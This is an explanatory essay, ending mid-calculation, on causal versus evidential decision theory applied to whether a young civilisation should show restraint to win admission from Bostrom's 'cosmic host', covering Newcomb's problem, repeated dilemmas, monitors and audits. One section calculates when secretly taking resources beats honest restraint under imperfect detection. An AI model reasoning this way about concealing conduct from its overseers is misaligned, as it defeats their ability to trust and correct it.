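# Causal decision theory and restraint for the sake of being admitted or trusted

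## What is causal decision theory, and how could being admitted depend on what an agent does?

Causal decision theory is a theory of rational choice under which an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects. Philosophers developed it in the 1970s and early 1980s in opposition to an older view, now called evidential decision theory, under which an agent should choose the act it would most welcome learning it had done. The two theories usually favor the same act, since the news that one has done something is mostly welcome because of what the act causes.

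They can differ when an agent's prospects depend on the trust of others. A bank, a club or a neighbouring state can accept an agent or turn it away, and may decide by watching what the agent does or by working out what it would do. Restraint, meaning giving up a gain that the others would object to, might then benefit the agent overall, even if it cares nothing about them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has raised a version of this problem in which humanity is the newcomer and far more powerful civilisations can refuse to admit it.

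### The student who thinks studying is pointless

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* begins with a student who is wondering whether to study for an exam. She reasons that she will either pass or fail, and that studying is wasted effort in either case, so she concludes that she should not study.

Decision theorists describe a choice like hers with acts, states and outcomes. Her acts are studying and not studying. The states are passing and failing: ways the world might be that exclude one another and between them cover every case. An act together with a state fixes an outcome, such as passing after a dull week, and each outcome has a utility, a number for how much she wants it. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives her these utilities:

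| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 |

Not studying is better by 4 if the student passes and by 6 if she fails, so she is right that it "dominates" studying, meaning that it does better in every state. Her mistake is to assume that her chance of passing is the same whether or not she studies. Suppose she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't. The expected utility of an act is the average of its possible utilities, each weighted by its probability. Studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has one of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

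So dominance is a safe guide only where the states are independent of the acts, and "independent" has more than one meaning. Passing is logically independent of studying, because all four combinations are possible, but that is too weak to rescue her argument. For the argument to work, studying must either have no influence on whether she passes or be no evidence about whether she passes. In her case studying is both an influence and evidence, so the two theories agree.

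### Causes and signs

One event can be evidence for another without causing it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, you have some reason to expect heads on the next toss, though the first toss does not affect the second. A person's own acts can also be evidence of things they don't cause. In the standard example, a person believes that smoking is harmless in itself, but that a gene causes both a taste for smoking and cancer. If that were true, smoking would be evidence of cancer but would not cause it.

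Evidential decision theory weighs each state by its probability given the act:

Evidential expected utility of A = Σ P(S given A) × U(S and A), summed over the states S.

P(S given A) is an ordinary conditional probability, the share of A-cases in which S also holds. It reflects any correlation between A and S, whatever its cause. Suppose, again using the textbook's figures, that smoking is worth 1 to the smoker, cancer costs him 10, and he puts the probability of cancer at 0.8 given that he smokes and 0.2 given that he doesn't. Smoking scores 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and abstaining scores −2, so by this formula he should abstain, even though he is certain that abstaining will do nothing for his health.

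The causal theory replaces the states with something that already contains the causal facts. David Lewis, whose version has become the usual reference point, called these dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis is a full statement of how the things an agent cares about do and do not depend causally on its present acts. The agent doesn't know which one is true, so it spreads its confidence over them:

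Causal expected utility of A = Σ P(K) × U(K and A), summed over the dependency hypotheses K.

The probability here is P(K), with no "given A" attached. An agent's act cannot alter which dependency hypothesis is true, and the theory refuses to let the act count as evidence about it either. The student's case shows how the formula nevertheless gives studying its due. Simplify her dependency hypotheses to three, with probabilities chosen to fit the 90% and 20% above:

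| What depends on studying | Probability | Utility of studying | Utility of not studying |
|---|---|---|---|
| She passes only if she studies | 0.7 | 1 | −2 |
| She passes either way | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
| She fails either way | 0.1 | −8 | −2 |

Multiplying each value by its probability and adding the results again gives totals of 0.1 and −0.6. The benefit of studying comes from the top row, where her act changes the outcome. The smoker has no such row, because either he will get cancer whatever he does or he will avoid it whatever he does. If c is his overall probability of getting cancer, smoking is worth 1 − 10c and abstaining is worth −10c, so smoking is better by 1 for every value of c.

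Statisticians distinguish evidential from causal decision theory in a different way. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes a choice problem as a set of equations, each giving what determines one variable. Under the evidential theory, the value of smoking is how well off people who in fact smoke are on average. Under the causal theory, it is how well off people would be if the equation that determines smoking were deleted and smoking were set to "yes". The gene is a cause of smoking, not an effect, so this change leaves it as it was.

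The evidential formula is simpler than the causal one and does not need a notion of cause, which philosophers have long found hard to define. Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory*, a reprint of his 1981 article, grants that the formula is elegant and economical and works well enough when the causal relations suit it. He objects that in other cases it recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news", which means getting oneself good news about matters one has no control over. Lewis acknowledged that not everyone accepts this objection.

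### Where the causal formula came from

The causal formula originated in a letter. *Letter to David Lewis* (Stalnaker, 1972) proposed that deliberation should use the probability of the conditional "if I were to do A, S would happen" instead of the probability of S given A. These probabilities can differ, since a smoker can be quite sure that giving up would not change his chances of cancer and still think that people who give up tend to be the healthy ones. In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, first published in 1978, Gibbard and Harper (1981) developed the proposal by calculating expected utility with each probability. Using the probability of S given A measures how welcome the news of an act would be, while using the probability of the conditional measures how well the act serves the agent's ends. They argued that a rational agent maximises the second quantity.

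Conditionals of this kind raise a difficulty, which Gallow illustrates with a bet in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*. Someone asks $100 for a ticket that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If you bought the ticket, you would lose either $99 or $100. But if there is no fact about how an untossed coin would have landed, then neither "I would lose $99" nor "I would lose $100" is true. Both get probability zero, and the formula values the bet at zero, as if it were harmless. Lewis avoided this by letting dependency hypotheses state what the chances would be under each act. Brian Skyrms distrusted everyday conditionals because they are ambiguous, so he divided the facts into those the agent can influence and those it can't, and averaged over the facts it can't influence. James Joyce's version uses the probabilities an agent should have when it supposes that it acts. The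 probability of each possible world in which it doesn't act moves to nearby worlds in which it does.

The choice between versions of causal decision theory hardly matters for restraint and admission. Gallow shows that they all give an act the same value if there is a definite fact about what would follow from it and some technical conditions hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise reports that they agree whenever a case meets their background assumptions. Lewis thought that he and the others shared one idea and differed mainly in emphasis. His formula is the most convenient here because it directly raises the question of which dependency hypotheses make another party's decision depend on what the agent does now.

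### Bostrom's cosmic host

*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) defines the cosmic host as the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the scale of the cosmos, meaning everything that exists, including other universes. The host might consist of civilisations spanning galaxies, superintelligent machines, beings running our world as a computer simulation, or a god or gods.

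Bostrom thinks that a host probably exists, because there are several independent ways it could. We may be living in a simulation, in which case there is at least one simulator. The universe may be infinite, as it would be if it is open or flat, looks much the same everywhere and has a simple overall shape. An infinite universe would contain infinitely many advanced civilisations, and even a finite but enormous one would very likely contain many. Some theories in physics imply many other universes. Many people believe in a deity on religious grounds. Humans may also build superintelligences that become a host themselves. Bostrom is more guarded about some of these possibilities than others. He says that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every quantum event plays out in all possible ways in separate branches, would strongly indicate that a host exists. But it might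 not change the expected amount of host, because the branches with advanced civilisations could carry little weight.

This is a fairly strong argument that powerful beings exist somewhere, since only one of the routes has to hold, but a much weaker argument that any of them can deal with us. A simulator could intervene in our world at will. But we and a civilisation in another universe could not reach each other at all, and in an infinite universe nearly all advanced civilisations are too far away for any signal to pass between us. The routes that best support a host's existence may well be the ones that put it out of reach. Bostrom writes that if intelligent life is sparse, there might be regions that no member of the host can physically reach, and ours could be one of them.

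More tentatively, he then writes that there *may* be cosmic norms, just as there are norms in a club, a culture or, with the Geneva Conventions, the world. These would be cooperative arrangements among members of the host, or rules that hold because each member does best to keep them while the rest do. If the members are in conflict or indifferent to one another, there might be little that counts as a norm. But they might also grow alike as they mature, or coordinate by modelling each other's choices, which would not require them to meet. A later commentary, *What can we say about the cosmic host*, sets out the underlying assumptions, each of which depends on the ones before it: that rationality is a useful guide to such beings, that some of them can coordinate at scale, that they have stable preferences about the cosmos at large, that those preferences bind us or at least give us prudential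 reasons, and that a superintelligence could discover those preferences.

Bostrom holds that if there are such norms, we have both moral and prudential reasons to respect them. Morally, cosmic norms might be part of what morality is. They might bind us as house rules bind a guest, or as the wishes of fellow passengers in a sleeping compartment bind someone strong enough to ignore them. Or the host might know more than we do about right and wrong, since it is far better than we are at finding out almost everything else. These moral reasons have their own literature, and only the prudential reason needs a theory of expected utility. Bostrom says we have that reason to the extent that conforming to the norms might shape the consequences for us, "directly or indirectly".

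Bostrom suggests that the host controls some places we care about and decides what to do there according to its models of how we act here. When actors like us take this dependence into account, the host's preferences indirectly affect what happens in regions it can't touch. Causal decision theory counts the dependence only if our acts help cause the host's decision, whereas evidential decision theory also counts it if our acts are only a sign of what the host has decided. Bostrom doesn't say which kind of dependence he has in mind. His manuscript is a draft outline (version 0.5) and doesn't argue for a decision theory. He mentions the subject once, in an appendix, where he says that how cooperative a new AI is may depend partly on its decision theory. Elsewhere he warns that "Game theory may be morally suspect", and that a hard maximising attitude could itself count against a newcomer.

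### An example with numbers

Imagine a young civilisation that has reached some resources which others would prefer it to leave alone: a cluster of stars, say. It can take them, which is worth 10, or hold back, which is worth 0. Separately, the others can admit it, meaning that they accept it as a partner they trust and cooperate with, or they can refuse. Admission is worth 100 and refusal 0. Call their decision the verdict. If the values simply add up, the civilisation faces this:

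| | Admitted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 100 | 0 |
| Take the resources | 110 | 10 |

Taking the stars is better by 10 in both columns. An adviser might say, "Either they will admit us or they won't, and either way we are better off with the stars." This is the same argument the student made, but whether it is also the same mistake depends on how the others decide whom to admit.

The judges might observe the act, waiting to see whether the civilisation takes the stars before they decide whether to admit it. There is then a causal pathway from the act to the verdict, a chain of effects by which the present act could change what the judges decide, as studying can change whether a student passes an exam. Bostrom mentions cases that would fit, such as a less advanced civilisation that later comes into physical contact with a more advanced one.

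Judges who cannot or will not wait could simulate the agent by building a model detailed enough to go through the agent's own deliberation, giving it the choice, and seeing what it picks. The statistician Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that this is the only way to predict a human choice almost perfectly, and that it is beyond present technology and perhaps beyond any. He adds that on a functionalist view of consciousness, which holds that a mind is a matter of what a system does and not what it is made of, the simulation would be conscious and its experience would be just like the original's. An agent that expects such a judge may therefore be unable to tell whether it is the original or the model, which complicates the claim that its choice comes too late to matter.

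Judges could instead base their forecast on general facts about what kind of agent they are dealing with and how such agents tend to behave. Neal's predictor of human choices might use a person's age, place of birth and grades in past courses, and he argues that ordinary statistical patterns could already be used to make such predictions with moderate accuracy. Judges of civilisations might look at how a species evolved or what sort of machines species like it tend to build. They would not use the agent's actual choice about the stars. That choice may still be a sign of the verdict, because a civilisation that finds itself holding back has learned something about what its kind is like, and so about what the judges probably concluded. The agent is then in the same position as the smoker, and as the chooser in Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already either put money in a box or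 left it out, based on a forecast of the chooser's decision.

Real judges could mix these methods. Neal's predictor may consult an agent's history, so a forecast can rest partly on past behaviour, and an act that comes too late to affect one verdict may still affect the next. The host's "models" of our conduct, as Bostrom calls them, could be full simulations or rough generalisations about young civilisations, and a host with many members might contain judges of every kind. A civilisation deciding what to do about the stars would have to divide its confidence among dependency hypotheses in which its restraint earns admission and others in which the verdict is the same whatever it does.

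## When does causal decision theory recommend restraint for the sake of admission?

Causal decision theory does not specify what an agent wants or how far ahead it looks. A shopkeeper who gives honest change because cheated customers would stay away follows the theory, even if he cares only about money. A young civilisation has the same kind of reason to leave the contested stars alone if holding back would make the others more likely to admit it. Whether that reason is strong enough depends on how much more likely admission becomes.

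### The break-even rule

Suppose the judges watch what the civilisation does before they decide, and that they would admit it with probability 0.8 if it held back and 0.3 if it took the stars. The gap between these numbers has to be an effect of the act, not just a correlation. If no judge would admit a newcomer *because* it took the stars, the civilisation can divide its confidence among three dependency hypotheses:

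| How the verdict depends on the act | Probability | Value of holding back | Value of taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted only if it holds back | 0.5 | 100 | 10 |
| Admitted either way | 0.3 | 100 | 110 |
| Refused either way | 0.2 | 0 | 10 |

Holding back is worth 80 and taking the stars is worth 40. Taking them is better by 10 in the last two rows but worse by 90 in the top row, which the adviser left out when he said that the civilisation is better off with the stars either way.

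To get a general rule, write V for the value of admission, c for what restraint costs, and h and t for the chances of admission after holding back and after taking. Holding back is worth hV and taking is worth tV + c, so holding back is better when

h − t > c / V.

In the example c/V is 10/100, so causal decision theory recommends restraint if restraint raises the chance of admission by more than 0.1. Only the size of this increase matters. A civilisation has good reason to hold back if doing so raises its chance from 0.05 to 0.2, but it should take the stars if restraint would only raise its chance from 0.9 to 0.95.

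The ratio of 10 to 100 is an assumption, and it could be quite different for other agents. Bostrom thinks that human values are easily satisfied by resources, so we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. A few more stars add little for people like that, so they give up little by holding back. An agent that always wants more would give up more. Bostrom also suggests that cosmic norms might allow a civilisation to use some of the resources it controls for its own purposes, in which case c covers only the part that others object to.

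### When the link itself is in doubt

A real newcomer wouldn't know whether anyone's decision depended on its conduct. Let q be its credence that there is a link of the kind just described, with an effect of 0.5. If there is a link, holding back is better by 40. If there is none, the verdict is the same whatever the civilisation does, and taking is better by 10. Holding back therefore has the higher expected utility when

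40q > 10(1 − q), which means q > 0.2.

Restraint is ahead by 5 at a credence of 0.3 and behind by 5 at 0.1. The chance of admission in the unlinked case does not affect the difference between the options because it adds the same amount to both.

So the theory can recommend restraint even if the agent thinks this will probably gain it nothing. With higher stakes, the required credence can be tiny. If admission were worth a million instead of 100, a credence just over 0.00002 would be enough, and it is hard for an agent to be sure that its credence in anything so strange is lower than that.

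But then it is also hard to rule out judges with the opposite preference, who would turn away a civilisation that left good stars unused. Bostrom argues that the host may want humans to build superintelligence, so he doesn't assume that it would always prefer newcomers to do less. If some judges would reward taking by as much as others would punish it, the credence in judges who reward restraint has to exceed the credence in judges who reward taking by 0.2. Raising the stakes lowers that margin too, but it doesn't show which credence is larger. The newcomer needs some reason to think that others prefer restraint, perhaps that they want the stars themselves.

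### Watching and signalling across space

Direct observation is the simplest causal pathway, and taking a star cluster might be easy to see, because machinery built around a star would block some of its light and give off waste heat. But this evidence could travel no faster than light. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), an essay on how to govern settled galaxies, points out that nearby galaxies might take millions of years to learn of an act of aggression and prepare a response. It concludes that any system that relies on observing and punishing wrongdoing across such distances is "doomed to failure".

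Forethought's conclusion is too strong as a claim about incentives, because a late reward can still be worth having. Suppose the verdict takes 2 million years to arrive and the civilisation has a one-in-a-million chance of dying out each year. It has about a 13.5% chance of surviving that long, so admission is worth 13.5 to it now instead of 100. If restraint raises the chance of admission by 0.5, that increase is worth about 7, less than the 10 it would get from the stars straight away. If the yearly risk were one in ten million, the chance of surviving would be about 82% and the same increase would be worth 41. Delay therefore removes the reason for restraint for fragile or impatient agents, but leaves much of it intact for very stable ones. The conclusion fits better where punishment can't undo the harm, as in one of Forethought's examples, where a civilisation triggers a process able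 to destroy the universe.

Forethought's own solution is for every probe leaving the solar system to carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" with enough power over the new colony to stop it from seizing other people's resources or causing astronomical suffering. If an older civilisation had placed a monitor near us, observation would be quick and the long delay would matter less, but there is no evidence that any has. And if a monitor simply blocked the forbidden act, the newcomer would have no decision to make.

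A civilisation could also try to speed things up by announcing its restraint. A message sent before the judges look in our direction might reach them sooner than news of our conduct, though they would have to understand it. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, note that advocates of contacting aliens assume we could decode and translate an alien radio message, and that the debate has hardly touched on the philosophical problems of translating an alien language. Aliens would face the same problems in reading our message. Even a clear message might achieve little, because a civilisation that planned to take the stars could send the same one. Leaving the stars alone is more convincing because it means giving something up.

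### Repeated dealings

Restraint is much easier to justify between parties who will deal with each other again. The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each choose to cooperate or defect. In a common version, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting is better whatever the other party does, so a causal decision theorist defects in a single meeting with no later consequences.

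If the parties may meet again, one of them can threaten to stop cooperating. The harshest version of this threat is a strategy called grim trigger: cooperate until the other party defects, then defect forever. Suppose you are playing against someone who follows it, and after each round there is a probability δ of another round. Defecting now gains you 5 − 3 = 2. It then costs you 3 − 1 = 2 in every later round, because the best reply to permanent defection is to defect as well. The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so cooperating is at least as good when

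2 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, which means δ ≥ 0.5.

For other payoffs, the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, and P is the payoff for mutual defection. With the payoffs above and δ at 0.8, permanent cooperation is worth 15 and defection is worth 9. A causal decision theorist cooperates in this case because defecting today would cause the other party to defect tomorrow.

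The calculation assumes that the other party is following grim trigger. Andres (2023), in *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, considers an agent who thinks the other party might defect from the start, which would leave the agent cooperating alone and getting 0. If the agent has to choose between grim trigger and always defecting, and thinks the other party equally likely to follow either, the threshold in our example rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If it gives grim trigger only a one-in-ten chance, the threshold is about 0.85. Andres's laboratory experiments support the idea that people worry about cooperating alone. Players cooperated more when the payoff for cooperating alone was higher, which shouldn't matter to someone certain of the other's strategy. Letting players talk beforehand raised cooperation, but this payoff still made a difference.

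A newcomer might also be unsure how much the other party cares about the future. *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (2010) studies this kind of uncertainty. Grim trigger can then sustain cooperation only if each player is patient enough and thinks it likely enough that the other will cooperate. A more patient player can be less confident that the other will cooperate, because it would lose more if cooperation broke down.

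Distance in space also delays the discovery of a defection. Suppose the other party discovers it only after k rounds and cooperates until then. With our payoffs, the defector gains 2 in each of those rounds and loses 2 in each round afterwards. Cooperation is the better choice only if δᵏ is at least 0.5, which means that the relationship must have at least an even chance of lasting until the punishment begins. For a delay of ten rounds δ has to be about 0.93, and for a hundred rounds about 0.993. The civilisation with a 13.5% chance of surviving 2 million years falls well short of the required 50%.

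In Forethought's example of such a bargain, Earl, on Earth, agrees to run "hedonium", meaning computation devoted to producing pleasure, if Andy in the Andromeda galaxy runs copies of Earl. After 2 million years, Earl learns that Andy never ran the copies. Earl can stop, but Andy has already had 2 million years of hedonium. Earl might never even find out, because from a distance a computer running hedonium may look just like one running copies of Earl.

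### Reputation and the growth of norms

Two parties that meet only once can still have reason to behave well if others will hear about it. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* explains that people may cooperate even with those they are unlikely to meet again, to keep a good reputation. This requires shared rules for how to treat someone with a given reputation and how each act changes that reputation. A newcomer would have to know roughly what those rules were. If the host regarded leaving a cluster untouched as ordinary behaviour, restraint would earn the newcomer no credit, although taking the cluster might still harm its reputation.

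Reputation also depends on news spreading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* mentions the suggestion that people are more courteous in villages than in big cities because they are more likely to meet again. This reason for courtesy is much weaker between galaxies. Forethought adds that warning all of Andy's possible trading partners could take even longer than warning Earl.

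Still, repeated contact is one way that cosmic norms might begin. Bostrom says that where members of the host interact physically, norms could develop much as they do among humans. This is most plausible for neighbours of roughly equal strength, which can hurt each other and so have reason to keep a rule that suits both. They would mostly meet along their borders, where each could check whether the other was taking stars, but each might have little idea what was happening thousands of light years inside the other's territory. Norms that arise this way would therefore probably deal mainly with what neighbours can see. Slow communication would also make haggling difficult, and favour simple policies that each side announces early and sticks to.

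Norms might spread further through influence. A powerful civilisation could find that rewarding distant newcomers for leaving certain stars alone takes fewer resources than occupying the stars itself. If occupation took few resources, it would not need anyone's restraint. And if it could impose its wishes on weaker civilisations with almost no effort, the result would look more like domination than a norm. Causal decision theory recommends the same choice to the weaker party in both cases, because a threat affects its prospects just as an agreement does. But being weak also makes it harder to rely on the stronger party's promises. A newcomer that held back and was refused anyway could do nothing about it, which is a reason to doubt that its chance of admission after restraint is close to 0.8.

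### Known last rounds

The threat of future non-cooperation does not deter defection in a round that both parties know is the last. If they know there will be exactly ten rounds, each does better by defecting in the tenth. Both can work this out in advance, so nothing they do in the ninth round will change the tenth, and they should defect in the ninth as well. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round, so they should defect from the first.

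People don't generally behave like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they play long games of known length much as they play games of uncertain length, except in the final few rounds. This needn't be a mistake. Backward induction requires each party to be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. If you think there is even a slight chance that the other party will answer cooperation with cooperation, it can be worth cooperating for most of the game. Some philosophers have argued that backward induction works even if the parties don't know which round is the last, as long as they know that the dealings can't go on past some limit. A civilisation might take the death of the stars as such a limit, but the argument would then require each side to work out the exact point at which the future stopped being worth protecting,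 and to expect the other to have done the same.

Cooperation can also survive a known last round under a newer definition of equilibrium. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) has each player follow grim trigger with the same probability in every round, so a player who defects occasionally can't save all its defections for the end. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who defects gains 2 immediately and loses 2 in each later round. In a three-round game, a defection is followed by two, one or no rounds, an average of one, so defecting brings no net gain on average. The result holds for any game of three or more rounds. It offers little to a causal decision theorist, who evaluates each act when the time comes. Such an agent can defect in the last round without having defected earlier, unless it has already committed itself to cooperating.

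Admission could itself create a last round. If the judges can never reverse their decision, a civilisation that held back only to get in loses that reason for restraint once it is inside. Sensible judges would anticipate this, and might admit newcomers in stages or keep the power to expel them, so that newcomers always had an incentive to behave well.

### Hiding instead of holding back

The judges respond only to the conduct they detect, so the civilisation could also take the stars in secret. Suppose disguising its use of the stars reduces the value of the outcome by 2 and leaves a 10% chance that the judges find out. They admit it with probability 0.8 if they don't find out, just as if it had held back, and with probability 0.3 if they do. Its overall chance of admission is 0.75, so taking the stars in secret is worth 75 + 10 − 2 = 83. That is more than the 80 it gets from real restraint,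 so causal decision theory recommends the disguise.

The judges could respond by treating secret taking more harshly than open taking. If they never admitted a civilisation they had caught hiding, one that took secretly would have a 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 chance of admission, and hiding would be worth exactly 80, the same as honest restraint. If detection were any more likely, honest restraint would be worth more. So causal decision theory can recommend real restraint even to an agent that could hide its taking, but this depends on how good the judges are at detecting it. An agent that values honesty for its own sake would have a further reason not to hide.

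### Later contact and later audits

Judges might be able to find out much more if they arrived in person. Besides physical contact, Bostrom describes two ways that actors outside the host's control could later come under it. A civilisation might build a superintelligence that becomes part of the host and has its creators within reach. Or the host might already be able to intervene but be holding off for reasons that later cease to apply. Such a host might also be simulating us, which raises separate questions.

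These cases suggest a reason to behave well even when nobody is watching. Mature civilisations would presumably be very good at reconstructing the past from archives, ruins and chemical traces. If one of them ever examined a newcomer's history, it might discover what the newcomer had hidden at the time. A civilisation that expects such an examination should assume that its secret acts may become public. Because admission is worth ten times as much as the stars, even a small risk of exposure is enough to deter it.

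Including superintelligence makes this argument stronger than it would be with alien visitors alone. An alien auditor might be millions of years away, or never come, whereas a superintelligence built on Earth would already be here, with human records to read. It would be a relevant judge only if it joined the host and cared how its makers had behaved. But the causal path from present conduct to its decision would be short, and wouldn't depend on any aliens being nearby.

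For an audit of either kind to deter misconduct, the evidence has to survive and the newcomer has to be unable to alter it. The auditor must also care about the conduct in question. It might excuse the seizure of a few stars a million years ago as a youthful lapse, or disapprove of something the newcomer never suspected was wrong. It also needs a reason to refuse admission, since refusal won't bring the stars back. It might want to discourage other newcomers, or to keep out a civilisation whose record suggests that it will misbehave again. In the latter case the auditor treats the conduct as a sign of character, but the conduct still causally affects the verdict through the record it left. Finally, the newcomer has to care about what happens to whoever is around when the audit takes place, who may be its very distant descendants.

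An audit might also cover how the civilisation made its decisions, which Bostrom thinks the host may scrutinise. If the auditor found minutes of a meeting at which the leaders calculated that restraint was worth 80 and taking the stars was worth 40, it might correctly conclude that they would have taken the stars if the calculation had favoured it. Such restraint is still better than taking if it raises the chance of admission enough, but it may raise it less than restraint from goodwill would.

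Purely prudential restraint may not last, either. Bostrom observes that some prudential reasons for respecting norms depend on uncertainty, and that a later, better-informed humanity might not have the same uncertainty. A civilisation with a credence of 0.3 in the link should hold back, but if it later became convinced that no one could ever have observed or audited what it did with the stars, the same calculation would favour taking them.

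## Why does it give no reason for restraint when conduct cannot affect the verdict?

Suppose the young civilisation is sure that nothing it does about the stars will change whether the judges admit it. They may have decided long ago, based on a forecast, or they may be too far away ever to learn what it did. That leaves only two dependency hypotheses: the judges admit it whatever it does, or they refuse it whatever it does.

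Let p be the civilisation's probability that the verdict is favourable. The act makes no difference to the verdict, so causal decision theory uses the same p for both acts:

Holding back: p × 100 + (1 − p) × 0 = 100p

Taking the stars: p × 110 + (1 − p) × 10 = 100p + 10

Taking is better by 10 for every value of p. Making admission more valuable doesn't change this, because it adds the same amount to both lines. High stakes could justify restraint when the civilisation gave a small credence to a link between its conduct and the verdict, but here that credence is zero.

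The accuracy of the forecast doesn't appear in the calculation, though it can affect p. A civilisation that notices itself leaning towards restraint, and thinks the judges are good forecasters, might raise p from 0.5 to 0.9. But it then has to use 0.9 for both acts, which gives 90 for holding back and 100 for taking.

It is tempting to bring the accuracy back in by describing the states differently:

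| | Forecast right | Forecast wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 100 | 0 |
| Take the stars | 10 | 110 |

Neither act dominates in this table. If the judges are right 95% of the time and we put 0.95 on the first column for both acts, holding back scores 95 and taking scores 15. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through the same redescription of a famous puzzle, and its answer applies here. The act can't change the forecast, but it can change whether the forecast is right. If the judges forecast restraint, holding back would prove them right and taking would prove them wrong. So if p is the probability that they forecast restraint, the forecast would be right with probability p if the civilisation held back and 1 − p if it took the stars. Taking is then worth 10(1 − p) + 110p, which is 100p + 10 again.

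### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick presented in a 1969 paper. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take the opaque box alone, known as one-boxing, or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast your choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. You know all this, and you want as much money as you can get.

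| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The million in Newcomb's problem corresponds to admission, the visible thousand to the stars, and one-boxing to restraint. The two problems are alike except that the stars are worth a tenth of admission, while the thousand is a thousandth of the million.

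*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the textbook that contains the student's utilities, works out the evidential answer for someone who is 95% confident that the prediction is correct:

One box: 0.95 × 1,000,000 + 0.05 × 0 = 950,000

Both boxes: 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000

So evidential decision theory recommends taking one box by a huge margin. The causal calculation uses only your probability that the million is there. If that is 0.5, taking one box is worth 500,000 and taking both is worth 501,000. Taking both is worth exactly 1,000 more whatever the probability is.

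The theories can disagree even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance. If it is equally good at spotting both kinds of chooser, the evidential theory favours one box once the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%. In the example of the stars, the threshold is 55%. But conduct and verdict must be correlated to some degree. If the judges chose newcomers by lot, restraint wouldn't even be a sign of admission, and both theories would recommend taking the stars.

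### The friend who can see into the box

The simplest argument for two-boxing is dominance: whatever the opaque box contains, you get $1,000 more by taking both. Unlike the student's studying, your choice has no effect on which state obtains. A one-boxer can still object that the box's contents are not evidentially independent of your choice, so two-boxers need a further reason to think that causal independence is the kind that matters.

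One argument for taking both boxes involves a friend who helped to fill them, knows what is in the opaque one, and has agreed to signal which choice would be better for you. She will signal that you should take both whether the opaque box is empty or holds the million, because you get an extra thousand either way. You would be wise to follow her advice, and you already know what it is, so you don't need the signal or even the friend. The civilisation could reason in the same way about a well-wisher among the judges who has read the verdict, and who would tell it to take the stars whatever the verdict was.

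A one-boxer might answer that people have to act on the information they have, not on what a better-informed friend knows. This is often right. Suppose rescuers don't know which of two shafts some miners are in. Someone who knew would tell them to block the miners' shaft, but given their ignorance, the best choice is arguably to block neither. The textbook points out that Newcomb's problem is different because you know what an informed adviser would say, and the rescuers don't. It seems odd to turn down advice you know is correct given all the facts.

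An exercise in the textbook makes evidential decision theory look even odder. Before you choose, the predictor threatens to show you what is in the opaque box unless you pay £100,000. Under evidential decision theory, you should pay. If you saw the contents, you would take both boxes whatever you saw, and a good predictor would have expected that, so refusing to pay is worth about £51,000. Paying and then taking one box is worth £850,000. A causal decision theorist would pay nothing, since seeing the contents wouldn't change her choice. An evidentialist can reply that refusing to pay is simply more bad news, and so a reason not to refuse, but paying to avoid free and relevant information is hard to defend.

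Two-boxers conclude that the evidential theory confuses good news with good effects. Learning that you were about to take one box would be good news, because the million would almost certainly be there, but taking one box does not put it there. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls such an act auspicious but not efficacious. Holding back from the stars is auspicious in the same way, because it suggests that the judges have already said yes, but it reduces the payoff by 10.

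Some philosophers think a perfect predictor would change this, because you would then simply be choosing between a million and a thousand. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives Howard Sobel's reply that a person who takes one box is then certain to get the million but would *still* have done better by taking both. This reply appeals to an outcome, $1,001,000, that you are certain will never happen, but people often base their choices on such outcomes. Someone standing well back from a cliff edge may be certain that she won't jump, and her reason for not jumping is still what would happen if she did.

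One-boxers have other arguments, the best known being that two-boxers end up poorer.

### Psychological twins

The same conflict can arise without any predictor, in a prisoner's dilemma that is played only once. In the textbook's version, two separated prisoners each confess or stay silent, and each cares only about the length of their own sentence:

| Your sentence | Partner confesses | Partner stays silent |
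|---|---|---|
| You confess | 5 years | 0 years |
| You stay silent | 8 years | 1 year |

Confessing saves you three years if your partner confesses and one year if your partner stays silent. Now suppose that your partner thinks much as you do, so you are 80% confident that you will both make the same choice. Counting each year as −1, the evidential theory gives:

Stay silent: 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−8) = −2.4

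Confess: 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 0 = −4

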